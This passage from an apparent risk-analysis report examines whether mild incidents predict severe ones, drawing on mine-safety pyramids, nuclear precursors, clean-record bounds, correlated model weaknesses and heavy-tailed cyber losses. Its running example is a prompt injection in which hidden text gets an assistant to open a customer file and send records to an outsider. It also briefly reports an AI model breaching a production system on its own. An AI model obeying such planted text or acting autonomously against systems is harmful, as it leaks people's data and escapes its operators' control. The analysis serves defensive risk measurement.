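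Analysts will probably agree less on possible harm, because they have to imagine what might have happened. If their reasons show that they imagined removing different safeguards, the rule needs clearer instructions. If they imagined removing the same safeguard but predicted different damage, they need more facts about what the agent could reach.

A second test would check whether the outcome influences the score for possible harm. Researchers could give 100 analysts the same description of a break-in, but tell half that the agents copied nothing and the other half that they copied 900 people's records. The agents' access and the safeguard that stopped them would be identical in both versions, so the average score for possible harm should be the same. If scores typically vary by about one level between analysts, an experiment of this size would measure the difference between the two groups'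 averages to within about 0.4 levels.

If the second group gives clearly higher scores, luck is still affecting the grade. To fix this, one person could score the actual harm and another, who doesn't know the outcome, could score the possible harm. If analysts still can't agree on the possible harm, the register should leave out that score and record only the facts behind it: what the agent could reach, how long it went unnoticed and what stopped it.

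## Whether frequent mild incidents reveal rare severe ones

Scoring a mild incident by the harm it could have caused assumes that mild and severe incidents share causes. Optimists see small failures as early signs of large ones, so a wholesaler could study its small data leaks to learn about one that would ruin it. Sceptics reply that disasters have their own causes, and that a company could stop every small leak without making a large one less likely.

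### Accident pyramids

Workplace safety researchers have argued about whether minor accidents indicate the risk of severe ones since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Heinrich drew the ratio as a triangle, and many managers concluded that reducing the harmless accidents at the bottom would also reduce the major injuries at the top.

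Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested the idea on 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. They estimated how much each extra event in one year multiplied the odds of a death at the same mine the next year.

| Event in the previous year | Odds of a death multiplied by | After adjusting for other events and hours worked |
|---|---|---|
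| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Injury without lost or restricted days | 1.19 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Near misses still predicted deaths after the adjustment, while most injuries did not. This is probably because about 75% of the near misses were falls of a mine's roof or rock face, which could easily have killed someone and so have more in common with a fatal accident than a sprained ankle does. However, the adjustment did not account for the type of mine. Roofs fall in underground mines, and nearly half the sample were sand and gravel operations, so near misses may partly reflect which mines are more dangerous anyway.

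The data don't support a fixed ratio. Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 near misses raise the risk as much as one disabling injury. But each near miss multiplies the odds by 1.08, so the figure should be about 25 (1.08^25 ≈ 6.8), or 16 with the adjusted numbers. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), which used the same government databases, also found that less severe incidents can predict deaths a year later, with significant caveats.

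Sceptics can point to BP's Texas City refinery, where a disaster in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. BP had already greatly reduced its rate of personal injuries. An independent panel, quoted by CBS News, found that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" this improvement as a sign that its refining processes were acceptably safe. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that a former General Motors safety director noticed that the hazards that killed workers there had nothing to do with sprains and strains.

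In cybersecurity, Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) gives some support to the view that frequent mild incidents reveal rare severe ones. It examined 103 of the largest losses from 2015 to 2019 and found that most began like ordinary incidents, with stolen passwords, backdoors or known flaws that nobody had repaired. But this does not show that ordinary incidents predict extreme ones, because if nearly every company has had a password stolen, those thefts can't be used to tell which company will suffer an extreme loss. State-linked attackers were also behind one in five of the large losses, and a company's record of petty crime may be of little use in predicting their attacks.

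### How nuclear regulators rank precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for precursors, events that complete part of the path to a severe accident. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that staff rank precursors by the probability that reactor core damage would have followed. A failed backup generator might score high even though it injured no one, and a worker's broken arm might score zero.

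Most reported events do not qualify as precursors. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) shows that initial screening removed 141 of the 165 reports from power plants in 2024. An earlier NRC report listed 138 precursors over a decade and dated the most recent one with a core damage probability of at least 1 in 1,000 to 2002.

Regulators can add up these probabilities to track the danger from year to year without waiting for an accident. If 20 precursors occur in a year and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in core damage, the expected number of accidents from them is 0.002. The method depends on a model of the plant that shows what else would have had to fail, and no comparable model exists for an AI system.

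### What 100 system-years without a severe event show

A company that has had no severe incident can still put an upper limit on the rate. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of a severe event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5%.

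For 100 system-years, the bound is 3% a year, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to one severe event every 33 system-years. A once-in-50-years loss like the wholesaler's risk B falls within that range. At $50 million per event, the expected loss could be as high as $1.5 million a year for each system. To lower the bound to 0.1% a year, companies would need 3,000 system-years without a severe event.

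Insurers already have loss-free records of this kind. Resilience saw no losses from AI-specific attacks, including prompt injection, in the first half of 2026, according to its *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026). If 1,000 of its customers had used AI throughout those six months, that would be 500 company-years, and the upper bound on the rate of such losses would be 0.6% a year.

IBM (2026), by contrast, reports that about one in five organisations suffered an attack on their AI models or applications, and that prompt injection attacks cost $5.89 million on average. Losses of that size would normally exceed an insurance deductible, so deductibles probably don't explain the difference. The two companies may instead have counted different groups and attributed different costs to AI.

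### Why 100 copies of one model are not 100 trials

The 3/n bound requires independent trials, and copies of one model are not independent. Suppose 100 companies run the same assistant for a year and none has a severe incident. Some failures would come from a company's own mistakes, such as giving the assistant access to the wrong folder. For those failures, the 100 companies are close to 100 independent trials, so the 3% bound is reasonable.

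Other failures would come from a weakness in the model that no attacker has discovered yet. Once somebody finds a hidden instruction that exploits it, the same instruction may work at all 100 companies. For this kind of failure, the record is more like a single trial of one model over one year. The exact upper bound on the yearly rate for n = 1 is 95%, so the clean record rules out almost nothing. Even five clean years with the same model would only lower the bound to 45%.

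Real cases fall somewhere in between, because the companies connect the assistant to different tools and documents. But sharing a model also changes what a bad year looks like. Here each of the 100 companies has a 1% chance of a severe incident every year:

| | Separate causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with none | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of 100 in one year | practically zero | 1% |

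An insurer could easily cover the companies in the first column, but if it covered those in the second, it would probably collect premiums for decades and then receive 100 claims at once.

Ordinary software already produces linked losses. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) analysed American insurance claims for incidents from 2019 to October 2025. Only 2% involved harmful code or crippling bugs in critical software from a supplier, but the worst 2.5% of those claims exceeded $100 million each, compared with $5 million for claims in general. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined the 50 largest incidents that affected several organisations. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of them, accounting for 99% of recorded losses.

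The developer of a shared model may be able to fix a weakness for everyone at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. This helps more if the developer learns of the weakness before attackers have exploited it widely.

### Heavy tails and the worst 1% of events

Even with independent events, mild incidents may say little about total losses if a few extreme ones dominate. The Pareto distribution is the usual model for such heavy-tailed losses. It gives the chance that a loss exceeds x as

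(m / x)^a

where m is the smallest loss the model covers and a, the exponent, sets how quickly large losses become rare. Each tenfold increase in size makes a loss 10^a times rarer, so a low exponent means a heavy tail.

If a is above 1, the worst share p of events causes this share of all losses:

p^(1 − 1/a)

The worst share p of incidents starts at a loss of m × p^(−1/a). In a Pareto distribution, the average of all losses above any threshold is that threshold times a/(a − 1), and the overall average is m times the same factor. Dividing the average loss in the worst incidents by the overall average therefore gives p^(−1/a), and multiplying by p gives their share of total losses, p × p^(−1/a).

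| Exponent a | How much rarer a loss ten times larger is | Share of losses from the worst 1% of events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 times | 5% |
| 2 | 100 times | 10% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 22% |
| 1.2 | 16 times | 46% |
| 0.7 | 5 times | No average exists |

A company that has never seen the worst 1% of events will still get its total losses about right if a = 2, but will miss almost half of them if a = 1.2.

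At a = 1 or below, the distribution has no finite average. The average of recorded losses never settles as the record grows, because sooner or later a new loss outweighs nearly everything before it. At a = 0.7, a list with ten times as many events typically has an average about 2.7 times as high. Ranking such risks by average past loss will usually understate them, especially when the record is short.

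### Disagreement about the shape of the tail

Several studies have put the exponent for cyber incidents below 1. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) analysed 956 losses of personal data and found an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for losses above about 70,000 records. The exponent was the same for businesses, schools, governments and medical institutions. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites two later studies that found exponents between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses.

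Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, found an even heavier tail, with an exponent that fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. Breaches of more than 50,000 records made up less than 10% of events but over 99% of the records lost. They also estimated that no breach at that time could exceed about 200 million records. With a tail this heavy, the average breach size is finite only if there is a maximum, and it depends on what that maximum is. If the limit were 400 million instead, the average large breach would be about 50% larger.

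Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, disagreed about the shape of the distribution. They tried more than 20 distributions on 2,253 American breaches, and only the log-normal fitted the whole set. A log-normal distribution can also produce enormous losses, but its mean is always finite. According to Edwards and colleagues, the tail that Maillart and Sornette found is indistinguishable from a log-normal tail. But the log-normal they fitted is less accurate above a million records, where the choice of distribution matters most.

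Edwards and colleagues also found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches over ten years, while Wheatley and colleagues found that large breaches were getting larger. Edwards and colleagues suggested that policymakers might do better to concentrate on the smaller breaches that are almost certain to happen. That makes sense for reducing the number of breaches, but the figures from Wheatley and colleagues suggest that policymakers who want to protect as many records as possible should concentrate on the large ones.

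Verizon's claims show how much the shape matters beyond the data. Half of the claims exceeded $83,000, a tenth exceeded $920,000 and one in 40 exceeded $5 million. The average was over $1 million, so about 90% of claims were below average. A Pareto curve and a log-normal curve can both pass exactly through the two upper figures and still disagree about larger losses:

| Loss above | Pareto (a = 0.82) | Log-normal |
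|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 1 in 40 claims | 1 in 40 claims |
| $100 million | 1 in 465 | 1 in 1,270 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 45,000 |

At $100 million, the two curves differ by less than a factor of three, which is tolerable for ranking risks, but at $1 billion they differ by a factor of 15. Moderate losses can therefore give a rough idea of losses somewhat larger than any on record, but not of the most extreme ones.

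Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, extrapolated from smaller cyber incidents to much larger ones. They used a language model to find more than 150 multi-victim events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, and measured each event's size by its number of victims. A Pareto tail with an exponent of about 0.74 was plausible, but the data could not rule out a log-normal one. Under the Pareto model, an event 100 times larger than the biggest in the data would happen every 206 years on average. That estimate is very uncertain, because its standard deviation across repeated fits was 621 years.

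The model predicts that an event ten times larger than the biggest in the data will happen once every 28 years, but a separate list of catastrophes contains nine such events in 28 years. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the losses on that list date from 1998 to 2004, and that a higher estimate for the reference event would leave only one such catastrophe since 2005. They may be right, but then the rate changed greatly within the period, which is another reason to doubt a forecast for the next 206 years.

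### How quickly old rates expire

Recent loss data also change quickly. Cybersecurity Dive reports that breaches at vendors caused 34% of the losses Resilience recorded in the first half of 2025 but 2.3% a year later. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) found that the severity of claims fell by more than 50% in the first half of 2025. The longer-term trend is upwards. The median loss in Verizon's data rose by 80% from 2019 to 2024, and Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025) estimates that a company's annual chance of an incident has nearly quadrupled since 2008.

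Rates for AI systems probably go out of date faster. Resilience notes that in the first half of 2026 researchers documented the first ransomware operation that ran from start to finish without a human, and the first AI model to breach a production system on its own. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. Most agents in 2025 could not have done these things, so the absence of such incidents that year is weak evidence about how often their successors will cause them.

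New versions also shorten the usable record. If 100 companies replace their model every four months, their experience with the current version never exceeds about 33 system-years, and the upper bound is 9% a year instead of 3%. They could count earlier versions too, but only by assuming the new model is no more dangerous than earlier ones.

Attackers add another kind of dependence, one absent from roof falls, because a criminal who reads about a successful prompt injection can copy it the next day. A mild leak can therefore raise the chance of a severe one. This supports the hopeful view in a way, although the warning may come very late. Defenders also react to incidents. Henderson and colleagues mention that during NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack, companies it had not yet reached switched off their computers to avoid infection.

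### Testing whether a precursor predicts severe leaks

Despite these problems, some mild incidents are useful precursors because they share a causal step with the severe event. For the wholesaler to lose all 60,000 customer records, the assistant would have to read a stranger's text, obey it, open the customer file and send the data out. A leak of 40 records through hidden text involves all of those steps. A made-up price in an answer to an employee involves none of them, so a fall in made-up prices would be as misleading as BP's injury rate.

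Companies can track the steps an attack requires even as attack methods change. A new trick may replace hidden white text, but a thief who works through an AI assistant still has to get it to send data to an outsider. Logs could show how often the assistant tries to send data this way.

Researchers could test a precursor by choosing it in advance and following 1,000 companies, as Yorio and Moore did with mines. They would divide the companies into two equal groups by how often the precursor occurred per 100,000 sessions in the previous year. Suppose 2% of the companies, or 20, have a severe leak each year. If the precursor predicts nothing, those cases should split about 10 to 10 between the groups. If companies in the upper half have twice the risk, the split should be about 13 to 7, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. After five years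 and 100 cases, a split of 67 to 33 would be convincing.

Investigators should also work backwards from the severe leaks. If only 5 of the 20 involved the assistant obeying a stranger's text, the sceptics would be mostly right, because even perfect tracking of that step could warn of no more than a quarter of the cases. A better test would be for a random half of the companies to block the step, for example by requiring approval before the assistant emails an outsider. If the precursor shares a cause with severe leaks, both should become rarer in that half. If only the precursor becomes rarer, the companies, like BP, have been relying on a measure that doesn't reflect the risk of severe incidents.

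None of this would reveal a weakness that all 1,000 companies share but no attacker has found, because a shared weakness would not make any company look riskier than the rest. Researchers would have to compare models instead, and there are far fewer models than companies. Five years of data from ten model families would give at most 50 model-years, and even if no failures occurred in that time, the rate could still be as high as 6% a year.
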